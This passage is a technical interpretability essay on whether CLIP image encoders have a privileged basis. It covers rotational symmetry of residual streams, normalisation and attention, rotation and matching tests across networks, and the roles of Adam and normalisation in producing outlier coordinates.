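*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this symmetry for transformers, calls it computational invariance, and uses it to make language models smaller. The method rotates the stream so that its new axes are the directions along which the activations vary most, then deletes the axes with the least variation. Only the deletion affects the model's predictions, since the rotation leaves them unchanged. In the largest LLAMA-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, this removed up to 25% of the parameters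 while keeping 99% of the model's performance on a set of test tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same symmetry to remove unusually large activations from language models, because they make it hard to store the numbers in four bits each. Its proof assumes that each layer normalises the stream before using it, as in CLIP-ViT.

Even the number of coordinates is partly a choice. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), the matrix in this argument need not be square. We could place the 768-dimensional stream inside a 1,000-dimensional one and have the model compute the same function.

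The rotation would thus invalidate a description of what "residual coordinate 17" responds to, even though no user of the model could detect the change. It would not affect a description of MLP neuron 17, because that neuron's activation on every image stays the same.

### Layer normalisation

CLIP uses full layer normalisation, which does more than set the length. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it computes

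$$\text{LN}(z) = \sqrt{D}\,\,\text{diag}(g)\,\frac{Cz}{\|Cz\|} + b, \qquad C = I - \frac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector whose entries are all 1. The matrix $C$ centres a vector by subtracting the mean of its coordinates from each one. The vector $g$ holds a learned gain for each coordinate, $\text{diag}(g)$ is the diagonal matrix of these gains, and $b$ is a learned shift.

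The gains don't privilege a basis, even though each applies to a single coordinate, because multiplying by a fixed number is a linear operation and another linear operation follows immediately. With two coordinates, gains of 2 and 1 followed by the weights $(1, 2)$ have the same effect as no gains and the weights $(2, 2)$. In general, we can replace $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}\,\text{diag}(g)$ and add $W_{\text{in}}b$ to the bias. The combined matrix can absorb a rotation like any other matrix.

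Centring singles out the all-ones direction, so layer normalisation doesn't commute with every rotation (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). If we added 5 to all 768 coordinates of the stream at one position, every later layer would subtract it before using the vector, and the encoder's output would be the same. No other direction has this property for every setting of the weights.

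This leaves two ways to rotate the stream. Ashkboos and colleagues centre the vectors before they enter the stream by multiplying each $W_{\text{out}}$ and the embeddings by $C$. The stream then always has a mean of zero, so RMSNorm can replace layer normalisation throughout, which allows any rotation. Alternatively, we can keep layer normalisation, fold its gains and shifts into the next matrices, and use only rotations that leave the all-ones direction unchanged. These rotations satisfy $CQ = QC$, so the earlier proof applies. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 independent angles, and this restriction removes 767 of them.

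The special direction also doesn't help find interpretable coordinates. It makes the same angle, about 88 degrees, with each of the 768 axes, so it favours none of them.

The extra normalisation at the input of a CLIP-ViT is a different matter. After each of the other normalisations, a matrix multiplies the result. After this one, the result goes directly into the stream. If $n$ is a vector after centring and division by its standard deviation, the stream begins as $\text{diag}(g)\,n + b$, and the rotated stream would have to begin as

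$$Q\,\text{diag}(g)\,n + Qb.$$

For gains of 2 and 1 and a rotation by 45 degrees, the matrix in front of $n$ is

$$Q\,\text{diag}(2, 1) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Rotating the stream mixes its coordinates, which a list of gains cannot do. Also rotating the patch vectors before the normalisation could help only among coordinates whose gains are equal in size. To rotate the stream of ViT-B/32 exactly, we therefore have to replace the 768 gains at the input with a full matrix of 589,824 numbers.

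Strictly speaking, CLIP-ViT as OpenAI built it does not have the full rotational symmetry. Whether this makes the residual coordinates privileged depends on whether we allow the extra matrix, and there is good reason to allow it. The gains are the same linear map for every image, and no later block depends on which axes they acted along, so one matrix at the input removes the dependence on the old axes from the rest of the transformer. One could also add matrices to a CLIP-ResNet, with $Q^{\top}$ before each ReLU on the stream and $Q$ after it, but every one of those ReLUs would still act along the old axes.

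We therefore have no architectural reason to expect individual residual coordinates of a CLIP-ViT to be meaningful. Training can still make some of them special, as Elhage and colleagues found in language models in 2023.

### Inside the MLP and attention layers

The GELU in the MLP's hidden layer privileges the axes. For example, CLIP's version of GELU maps $(3, -1)$ to about $(2.98, -0.15)$, but rotating the point by 45 degrees, applying the function and rotating back gives about $(2.90, -1.07)$. The twelve MLPs of ViT-B/32 contain 36,864 hidden neurons. The neurons in each MLP can be reordered independently of those in other MLPs, because they connect to the residual stream only through matrices.

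Each neuron also has a direction in the stream, the column of $W_{\text{out}}$ that its activation multiplies. Rotating the stream rotates all of these directions together and preserves the angles between them, so they keep their distinct role in the computation. But a CLIP-ViT has 36,864 of them in a 768-dimensional space, and nothing in the architecture aligns them with the coordinate axes.

In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues were optimistic in theory about interpreting MLP neurons, partly because of the activation function and partly because a layer four times as wide as the residual stream has more room for features. But they found most of these neurons hard to interpret in the language models they studied.

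Attention is nonlinear too, but its nonlinearity is in a different place. For each position, a head computes a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, which have 64 coordinates each in ViT-B/32. How much weight one position gives to another depends on the product of its query with the other's key. If we rotate both by the same matrix $R$, then

$$(Rq)^{\top}(Rk) = q^{\top}R^{\top}R\,k = q^{\top}k,$$

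and the weights stay the same. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves this for a whole attention layer, including biases. The freedom is in fact larger than rotation, because we could apply any invertible matrix $M$ to the queries as long as we applied $(M^{-1})^{\top}$ to the keys. Even the lengths of queries and the angles between them are therefore arbitrary.

The third vector that a head computes for each position is its value, $v$. The head outputs an average of these vectors, with attention weights $a_j$. If we rotate every value by a matrix $S$, then

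$$\sum_j a_j\,(S v_j) = S \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

and the output matrix can absorb $S^{\top}$. So it makes no more sense to ask what coordinate 5 of a query, key or value responds to than it does for a residual coordinate. The attention pooling in a CLIP-ResNet has queries, keys and values of the same kind, in 40 heads for RN50x4, and the argument applies there as well.

However, we can't generally rotate the queries and keys of one head into those of another, because each head computes its attention weights separately, from its own query-key products. So the architecture fixes each head's 64-dimensional space, but not the axes within it.

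The attention weights have a privileged basis. A head computes them with a softmax, which exponentiates each query-key product and divides by the total, and each weight belongs to one position. In ViT-B/32, every position has 50 weights per head, one for each of the 49 patches and one for the class token. A map of these weights over the image has a definite meaning in the computation, unlike the coordinates of a query.

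### The shared embedding

Cosine similarity depends only on angles, so rotating all the image and text vectors together leaves every similarity unchanged. According to the documentation of OpenAI's *CLIP* software, the model's scores are these similarities multiplied by 100, so they don't change either. Both kinds of image encoder, and the text encoder, end with a matrix that maps into the shared space. The rotation can be built into these matrices and any biases without adding new parts to the model.

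Image and text embeddings must rotate together to preserve their similarities. If an image and its caption both had the vector $(1, 0)$, rotating only the image by 90 degrees would lower their similarity from 1 to 0. But no joint rotation is preferred over another, in either CLIP-ResNet or CLIP-ViT. RN50x4's 640 output coordinates are therefore not neurons, although the 2,560 channels just before its pooling layer are.

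| Site | CLIP-ResNet | CLIP-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units inside a block | Privileged by ReLU. Free to reorder and rescale. | Privileged by GELU in the MLP. Free to reorder only. |
| Residual stream | Privileged by the ReLU after each addition. All blocks of a stage share one order and scale. | Not privileged, if we allow a full matrix after the input normalisation. Centring singles out the all-ones direction, which is not an axis. |
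| Queries, keys and values | Not privileged (these occur only in the attention pooling). | Not privileged, but each head keeps its own space. |
| Attention weights | Privileged by softmax. Each weight belongs to a grid position or to their average. | Privileged by softmax. Each weight belongs to a patch or to the class token. |
| Final image embedding | Not privileged. | Not privileged. |

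## Do trained encoders favour their own axes over rotated ones?

We can't tell from an encoder's architecture whether training aligned concepts with its axes. A CLIP-ResNet could have spread each concept over hundreds of channels despite its ReLUs, and a CLIP-ViT could have aligned some concepts with its residual coordinates. Researchers test this by comparing a trained network's own (native) axes with randomly rotated ones.

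### How a rotation test works

Suppose a table $X$ holds a layer's activations, with one row per image and one column per unit. A rotation test then goes as follows:

1. Choose a property that depends on the axes, such as the number of units that detect a nameable concept, and measure it on $X$.
2. Draw a random rotation $Q$. One way is to fill a square matrix with normally distributed random numbers and then adjust its columns until they are perpendicular and have length 1.
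3. Compute $XQ$, whose columns hold the activations along the new axes, and measure the same property again.
4. Repeat with other rotations to see how much the result varies by chance.

After a random rotation of a 256-unit layer, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones, with weights of about 1/16. A unit that detects lamps therefore contributes a little to every new coordinate and usually doesn't dominate any of them. Since a rotation loses no information, any change in the property being measured must come from the choice of axes.

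The rotation can also be gradual. Any rotation consists of turns within separate planes, and the fractional rotation $Q^{\alpha}$ turns each plane by a fraction $\alpha$ of its full angle, so $\alpha = 0$ gives the native axes and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fully rotated ones. Some researchers also search for the rotation that maximizes the property, which shows how far the native axes are from the best ones.

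Some properties change under rotation for a trivial reason. After a ReLU no coordinate is negative, but a rotation usually makes some coordinates negative. A test based only on negative values would therefore single out the native axes even in an untrained network. To show that training privileges the native axes, we need a property that the nonlinearity doesn't produce by itself, or an untrained network for comparison.

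### Early tests on convolutional classifiers

An early comparison found no advantage for single units. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, and a network that classifies handwritten digits. For each unit $i$ they picked the held-out images $x$ with the highest values of

$$\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle,$$

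where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector and $e_i$ points along axis $i$. The top images for a unit shared some property, such as a round stroke in the lower part of a digit. When the researchers replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$, the top images again had something in common, such as a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the space of activations as a whole carries the meaning, not the individual units.

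Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions by looking at short rows of images, without scoring them. Their pictures show that random directions can look meaningful, but units might still look meaningful more often or more clearly. We might also expect a theme along any direction, because a trained classifier tends to give similar images similar activations. The images furthest along any one direction are therefore often close to one another.

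Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a count. They used a collection of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Their method enlarges a unit's activation map to the size of the image and marks the places where the activation is among the top 0.5% of that unit's values. If $M$ is the set of marked pixels and $L$ the set of pixels that show a concept, both taken over the whole dataset, the score is

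$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A unit's score falls when it marks pixels without the concept or misses pixels that show it. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its IoU with its best-matching concept was above 0.04, and summarised a layer by the number of different concepts with a detector.

This is a lenient standard. If a unit marks 100 pixels and the concept covers 100, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, since $8/192 \approx 0.042$. Even so, among units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

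The rotation test used the 256 units of that layer, in an AlexNet trained to recognise types of scene. A random rotation reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%. With partial rotations, the number fell further the more the axes turned. A longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also reports a significant drop for both networks it tested. For most of the concepts it illustrates, the best single unit was a better match than the best rotated axis.

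Random axes still detected about a fifth as many concepts as the native ones, so it isn't surprising that Szegedy and colleagues saw themes along random directions. But the concept count is much better evidence than their observation of how units differ from random directions, because it scored both with the same procedure. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) extends both lines of work with a test that measures how unevenly activation vectors are spread over directions. The test applies to any network suspected of having a privileged basis.

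The AlexNet result suggests that CLIP favours its own axes too, but the evidence is only indirect. The result comes from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, and Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP. However, AlexNet has no residual stream and learned from scene labels instead of captions. The labelled concepts used to test it also include nothing like "Donald Trump in a photograph, a drawing or writing". Rotating the 2,560 channels of RN50x4 would probably destroy many of its concept detectors too, but we can't infer how many from the 80% drop in AlexNet.

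### Do separately trained networks agree on their axes?

Another way to test the axes needs no list of concepts. If training picked axes arbitrarily, two networks trained from different random starting weights might agree on which images are similar, but their individual units would match no better than random directions do. Many popular measures of similarity between networks can't detect this, because they give the same answer after any rotation. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a measure that does depend on the axes. For two networks with $N$ units each, it pairs every unit $x_i$ of one with a unit $y_{p(i)}$ of the other and takes the average correlation under the best pairing $p$:

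$$\max_{p}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{corr}\big(x_i,\, y_{p(i)}\big).$$

When two networks differ in size, a unit in one can be partly matched to several units in the other. Khosla and Williams found that units matched better than chance in deep layers of artificial networks and in brains.

Neurons in two networks can match better than chance even when the networks are far from sharing a basis. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) used a similar one-to-one pairing on small ResNets. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed how well their neurons matched, and the match stayed far from perfect. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. This may be because untrained units compute simpler functions, which are easier to match. Comparing trained networks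 with untrained ones mixes this effect with any agreement on the axes. Comparing native axes with rotated ones in the same trained network avoids that problem.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a network can adapt to new axes. They took a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class image set, with 92% accuracy. They applied a random rotation just before the first layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. Then they did the same with the next layer, and so on through the network. Accuracy fell significantly, and it fell more in later layers. The drop was similar when the frozen layers had random weights that were never trained.

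This finding agrees with the symmetry argument for ReLU and extends Godfrey and colleagues' test of a single layer. Together with the matching result, it suggests that a convolutional network needs suitable axes, but that many sets would work. This is consistent with the differences Goh and colleagues saw between CLIP-ResNets.

In a further experiment, Brown and colleagues copied the first blocks of one trained network into a second, froze them, and trained the remaining blocks from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to make the later units of the two networks match significantly better, both in a ViT and in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. This could happen in a ViT even if its axes were not otherwise special, because the frozen blocks write information into particular coordinates of the residual stream and the new blocks have to read it from there. If we rotated the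 original network's stream and copied the rotated blocks instead, the second network could inherit the rotated coordinates just as well.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on convolutional networks in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). They found consistent axes across individual brains, across convolutional networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images. They also report that the native axes need fewer active neurons and fewer connections to later stages than alternative axes do. Because this consistency held across learning objectives, a CLIP-ResNet probably shows some of it too.

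Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tried to show that privileged axes help a network perform its task in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025). They trained 180 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, rewarding each one either for matching the axes of a reference network or for avoiding them. Matching gave higher accuracy in every layer, and the difference grew with depth. But their measure of alignment depends on how images are arranged in the layer as well as on the axes, so networks trained to avoid the reference may have done worse because they also avoided a useful arrangement. Training networks to match a rotated copy of the reference would separate the two effects.

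### Residual coordinates in vision transformers

Robinson and Bonner (2025) come closest to testing a CLIP-ViT's residual stream, in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?* They compared the activations of image networks with functional MRI recordings of one person in the Natural Scenes Dataset looking at photographs. Functional MRI records activity in small blocks of the brain called voxels. If a few coordinates of a network predict the brain responses much better than a few rotated coordinates do, the native axes are special in at least this respect.

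Robinson and Bonner first fitted a regularised regression from all of a layer's coordinates to all of the voxels. This gave each coordinate $i$ a vector of coefficients $\beta_i$, one per voxel, and they used its length $\|\beta_i\|$ to measure how much the coordinate contributed. They then refitted the regression with only the top $p$% of coordinates and measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out data. Repeating this for many values of $p$ gave a curve for each network.

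The choice of axes matters only when the regression can use just some of the coordinates. Suppose one coordinate on the native axes carries everything that predicts a certain voxel. A random rotation spreads that information over hundreds of coordinates, so a regression that keeps only a few of them loses most of it.

They compared the curve for the native axes with curves for ten random rotations and for principal components. Principal component analysis rotates the axes so that the first new axis has the largest possible variance, the second has the largest possible variance at right angles to the first, and so on. A few of these axes often capture much of a layer's activity, so the researchers expected them to do well. If $A$ summarises the height of a curve, their specialisation score is in essence

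$$\frac{A_{\text{native}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{PC}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

The score is 0 when the native axes do no better than random ones and 1 when they do as well as the principal components. For example, hypothetical values of 0.30 for the native axes, 0.20 for random ones and 0.32 for principal components give a score of $0.10/0.12 \approx 0.83$.

Robinson and Bonner tested ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B networks trained with supervised classification, self-supervised learning (which uses images without labels) or CLIP. They found specialised coordinates in some of the networks but not all. In some of the transformers, the native axes did as well as the principal components, even though the outputs of transformer blocks don't pass through a nonlinearity.

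ViTs trained with CLIP or self-supervision had more specialised coordinates than the ViT trained to classify ImageNet. The architecture gives all of these ViTs the same symmetry, so the difference must come from training. Captions can't be the whole explanation, because self-supervised ViTs don't use them. CLIP also differs from the supervised ViT in its training data and probably in many details of the training procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

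The result is the best reason so far to think that the residual coordinates of a CLIP-ViT aren't arbitrary. But it comes from only one person's brain, and the error bars reflect only the choice of random rotations. We therefore can't tell how much the scores would vary between people, or between ViTs with the same training but different starting weights.

Using a brain as the target also limits what we can conclude about concepts. A coordinate could help to predict voxels because it tracks the amount of fine detail in a picture, or several things that drive the same part of the brain. Each voxel averages over many biological neurons, so predicting one well isn't evidence that a coordinate responds to a single subject. Conversely, a residual coordinate that detected lighthouses might add almost nothing to the score if few of the photographs contained a lighthouse.

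A few coordinates with very large values might also cause much of the effect. Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues, in *A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks*, examined a CLIP-trained ViT-B/16 and found that some patches, mostly background, had vectors with a few very large coordinates and values near zero elsewhere. The pattern was almost identical from image to image, with an average correlation of 0.996. In most layers after it appeared, it was close to the first principal component of all the patch vectors. In those layers, the first principal component therefore lies mostly along a few native axes, while a random rotation spreads it over all the axes. That could make native axes look as good as principal components even if the other coordinates were arbitrary.

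This probably isn't the full explanation, because the supervised ViT in the same study had a similar pattern, but supervised ViTs scored lower in the brain comparison. Robinson and Bonner don't say whether they put the coordinates on a common scale before the regression. Repeating the test with equal scales, and again without the largest coordinates, would show how much the result depends on those coordinates.

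The study also provides little evidence about how CLIP's two designs differ. It includes a ResNet-50 and CLIP training, but its text explicitly links CLIP training only to the ViT. A standard ResNet-50 classifier's score can't substitute for a CLIP-ResNet's, because the two models differ in their training and final pooling layer.

### A more detailed test on language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the matching test of Khosla and colleagues to the residual streams of language models. They studied 12 models from six families, including GPT-2, LLaMA and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. For two models $X$ and $Y$ that had read the same sentences, they matched each unit $j$ of $Y$ with the unit of $X$ whose activations correlated most strongly with it, whether positively or negatively:

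$$i^*(j) = \arg\max_i \big|\text{corr}(X_i, Y_j)\big|.$$

They then measured each matched pair's correlation on sentences they hadn't used for matching, and averaged over all the units of $Y$. Choosing the best of hundreds of candidates always produces some high correlations by chance, and using new sentences removes this bias. To test whether the axes mattered, they rotated $X$ and repeated the whole procedure, including the matching.

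Several units of $Y$ can share one partner in this procedure. Khosla and Williams warned that such scores make a network with many units look similar to everything. This would be a problem when comparing large models with small ones, but a rotation leaves the number of units unchanged, so the comparison between native and rotated axes is fair.

With Pythia-160M as the reference model, the average correlation was 0.27 on native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference (0.021 before rounding) appeared in all 12 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.027. Rotation reduced the variance explained from roughly 7% to 6%. Most of the match therefore comes from similarities that remain after rotation, and the native axes add a little. Two copies of Pythia with different random seeds matched better overall, at 0.30, but their correlation fell by about as much after rotation.

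De Varda and colleagues repeated the test with other targets in place of the second model. These targets were brain recordings of people reading sentences, and properties of words and sentences, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is.

| Target | Drop in correlation after full rotation | Cases with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
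| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Categories (such as caterpillars and insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Ratings of sensory qualities | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Ratings of emotional qualities | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

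The correlations for brain responses were low to begin with, so even small drops are proportionally large. In the second experiment, the correlation fell from 0.071 to 0.052, a loss of about 27%.

The researchers then searched for the best rotation by gradient descent, starting from the native axes. On new data, this rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target, and the gap was large for other models and linguistic properties. One rotation shared by all 16 linguistic tasks worked about as well as a separate rotation for each, so a single set of axes would have suited all of these properties better than the native ones. De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical" because they are better than random axes but much worse than the best.

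Very large activations could have distorted this test too. The researchers found that activations at the first token of each sentence, and at the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, were often orders of magnitude larger and inflated the results, so they left those tokens out. When they tested whether a few coordinates were enough to read off a linguistic property, they also put all the coordinates on the same scale. The weights used to read off the property were still concentrated on fewer coordinates than after random rotations. These precautions make it less likely that a few huge values explain the advantage.

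The advantage also grew with training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points during training and found an average gap of 0.003 at the start, which wasn't significant, and 0.014 at the end. The gap grew in all five model sizes, mostly late in training. The architecture may contribute a little, but most of the advantage is learned, possibly because of how the optimiser updates individual weights.

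### What a small advantage means for single units

An average gap of 0.02 could arise in very different ways. Suppose the second model has 768 coordinates. If each matched 0.02 better on native axes, we would learn little more from any single coordinate than from a random direction. But if 38 coordinates matched 0.4 better and the rest didn't improve, the average gap would also be about 0.02, and those 38 would be well worth studying. The gap appears in every pair, so it is very unlikely to be an accident, but that consistency doesn't show which of these cases we have.

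For the same reason, a gap of zero wouldn't rule out individual exceptions. If one coordinate out of 768 matched perfectly on native axes and not at all after a rotation, it would raise the average by only 0.0013. Searching for a lighthouse coordinate therefore requires testing that coordinate against the best match among rotated axes. Even a positive result wouldn't show that the coordinate responds only to lighthouses.

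The distance to the best rotation better indicates what a list of units would miss. In the language models, much of the structure the tests could detect lay along directions other than the native axes. Studying only single residual coordinates would reveal more than expected by chance but miss most of this structure. Methods that search for directions can find it, but those that completely ignore the native axes discard some information.

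How far this applies to CLIP is uncertain. Language models and CLIP-ViTs both have a residual stream with no elementwise nonlinearity on the running sum. But the language models process words instead of image patches, and most of them learned to predict the next word instead of matching images with captions. The direction of the effect may well carry over, and Robinson and Bonner's result for CLIP-trained ViTs is in the same direction, but there is no good reason to expect a gap of the same size. Both studies measured the residual stream, so they provide no evidence about a CLIP-ViT's MLP neurons.

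De Varda and colleagues say that the convolutional vision networks tested by Khosla and colleagues have native axes much closer to the best rotation than language models do. They suggest that language may require a model to reuse the same units for many purposes, from grammar to meaning. The difference in architecture could also be responsible. Testing a CLIP-ViT would help to separate these explanations, since it processes images but has a transformer's residual stream. The kind of input would look more important if its native axes were close to the best rotation, and the architecture would if they were far from it, as in the language models. Robinson and Bonner found that some ViTs' native axes do as well as principal components, which slightly favours the input explanation. However, they didn't search for the best rotation, and principal components needn't be close to it.

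## Why would a transformer's residual coordinates become special in training?

Nothing in the equations of a CLIP-ViT favours its residual coordinates, yet in some trained transformers the native axes do better than random ones. The main suspected cause is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. If the optimiser handles each weight separately, two copies of a network that compute the same function in different coordinates can come to compute different functions after further training.

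### How Adam depends on the axes

A gradient $g$ lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of data and subtracts a multiple of it, $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Radford and colleagues trained both kinds of CLIP encoder with a different optimiser, Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight: $m$ for its gradient and $v$ for the square of its gradient. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, write the update as

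$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where every operation applies to each weight on its own and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A weight with consistently small gradients therefore moves about as far as one with consistently large gradients.

Suppose two weights have had the gradient $(3, 1)$ for many steps, so that $m = (3, 1)$ and $v = (9, 1)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, SGD changes the weights by $(-0.3, -0.1)$. Ignoring $\epsilon$, Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, $\sqrt{v}$, and changes the weights by $(-0.1, -0.1)$.

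If we describe the same two weights in axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about $(1.41, 2.83)$. SGD takes the step $(-0.141, -0.283)$, and rotating this back gives $(-0.3, -0.1)$, as before. Adam again takes the step $(-0.1, -0.1)$, but in the new axes. Rotating it back gives $(-0.141, 0)$, so Adam now moves only the first weight instead of both.

The same thing happens to the matrices around a residual stream. If we rotate the stream by $Q$, a matrix $W$ that writes to it becomes $QW$, and its gradient $G$ becomes $QG$. An SGD step gives

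$$QW - \eta\,QG = Q(W - \eta G),$$

so the rotated model remains a rotated copy of the original however long we train it. Random starting weights don't normally favour any direction either, which leaves SGD with almost nothing that could single out a coordinate. (The learned gains in layer normalisation are a possible exception, since each belongs to one coordinate during training.) Adam's division breaks the equation. This shows that Adam can make residual coordinates special, but not that it does, or what the special coordinates would look like.

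### Tracing outlier coordinates to the optimiser

Elhage and colleagues studied this question in 2023 because Tim Dettmers had found residual coordinates in large language models that were up to 20 times larger than any other. In their own 200-million-parameter model, they counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers among its 1,280 coordinates.

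They also wanted a measure without an arbitrary threshold and chose kurtosis, which reflects how heavy the extremes of a distribution are. For the vector $h$ at one token (a piece of text in a language model, an image patch in a ViT), with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over its $d$ coordinates, it is

$$\text{Kurt}(h) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

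A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If the model represented each feature along a random direction, each feature would add roughly normally distributed values to the coordinates. Sums of such values are also roughly normal, so the kurtosis across coordinates, averaged over many tokens, should be about 3. If 767 coordinates followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the 768th had the value 20, the kurtosis would be about 90. A random rotation would spread the 20 over all the coordinates, contributing about 0.7 in size to each, and the kurtosis would fall back to about 3.

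The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating its activations brought it almost exactly to 3. A value well above 3 is therefore good evidence of special axes. A value near 3 doesn't rule them out, as Elhage and colleagues note, because activations can also look normal along axes that matter.

They then tested possible causes. Layer normalisation depends slightly on the axes, because it subtracts the mean and applies a separate gain to each coordinate. They trained a model with a version that skips the subtraction and uses one gain for all coordinates. This model performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

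Limited numerical precision was another possible cause. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model, which mixes these features across coordinates, changed its loss by much less than the differences between models with different random seeds.

Elhage and colleagues trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one model, every layer used the same rotation. In the other, every read from the stream and every write to it had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the original. The stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in both, so a transformer doesn't need outlier coordinates to work.

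The model with one shared rotation still had outliers, but they lay along the axes in which its layers computed, not those of the residual stream. Adam rescales the weights along those same axes. With separate rotations, only small traces of outliers remained, mostly in early layers. A single layer seems to have little effect, and large outliers seem to develop when many layers share axes. Elhage and colleagues provisionally concluded that Adam was responsible because it was the strongest axis-dependent operation left, but they had not trained a model without it.

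In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a language model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum, which averages recent gradients but doesn't rescale them. They report that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD. They trained both models to the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps with SGD, so the difference can't be explained by the SGD model having learned less.

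They call this conclusive, and it nearly is for this model. The evidence comes from one small language model, though, and they leave open what in Adam makes features line up with coordinates.

### Normalisation contributes too

He and colleagues agree that Adam matters but disagree that normalisation doesn't. Elhage and colleagues had replaced one kind of normalisation with another. He and colleagues removed the usual normalisation from the blocks and made other changes to keep training stable, including smaller block outputs and a limit on how sharply attention can focus. With Adam and 7 billion parameters, the standard model's kurtosis exceeded 600, while the modified version stayed under 10 and reached about the same loss. (They average each coordinate's size over inputs before computing kurtosis and don't subtract the mean, so their scale starts at 1 and isn't comparable with the values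 above.)

They also replaced Adam with SOAP, which still takes adaptive steps but runs Adam in rotated axes, computed separately for each weight matrix and updated during training. In a standard transformer with 125 million parameters, the switch reduced the average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1, and the model's predictions improved. This fits the experiment with separate rotations, since under SOAP the matrices no longer share one set of axes for rescaling. Smaller learning rates and a larger $\epsilon$, which makes Adam's steps less adaptive, also tended to reduce outliers.

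An identity in the same work suggests how the two causes might interact. Take $n$ inputs with activation vectors $h_a$, scaled so that the average squared activation is 1, and let $x_i$ list the values of coordinate $i$ over all the inputs. If $K$ is their version of kurtosis, then

$$n^2 d\,K + \sum_{i \neq j}\langle x_i, x_j\rangle^2 = \sum_{a,b}\langle h_a, h_b\rangle^2.$$

The right side is large when different inputs have similar vectors, and rotation doesn't change it. The left side splits the same total between outliers and correlations among coordinates. Suppose every input has the vector $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$. Only the first coordinate is nonzero, so $K = 2$, the highest possible value for two coordinates. After a 45-degree rotation every vector is $(1, 1)$ and $K$ falls to 1, but the total is still $4n^2$ because the two coordinates are now correlated.

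When a layer gives very similar vectors to different inputs, the shared part must appear in a few huge coordinates, across many correlated ones, or both. He and colleagues found that the layers with the most extreme outliers tended to be those with the most similar vectors. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that Adam is bad at building up the correlations and so produces outliers, whereas SOAP spreads the shared part across many coordinates. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the identity alone, which allows any division between outliers and correlations.

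The explanation probably applies to CLIP-ViTs too, though none of these experiments trained one with SGD. He et al. compared the optimisers on image classification with a plain MLP, and Adam again produced more outliers. CLIP-ViTs also normalise the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP, as the outlier-prone language models do.

### Would a hard task align the axes?

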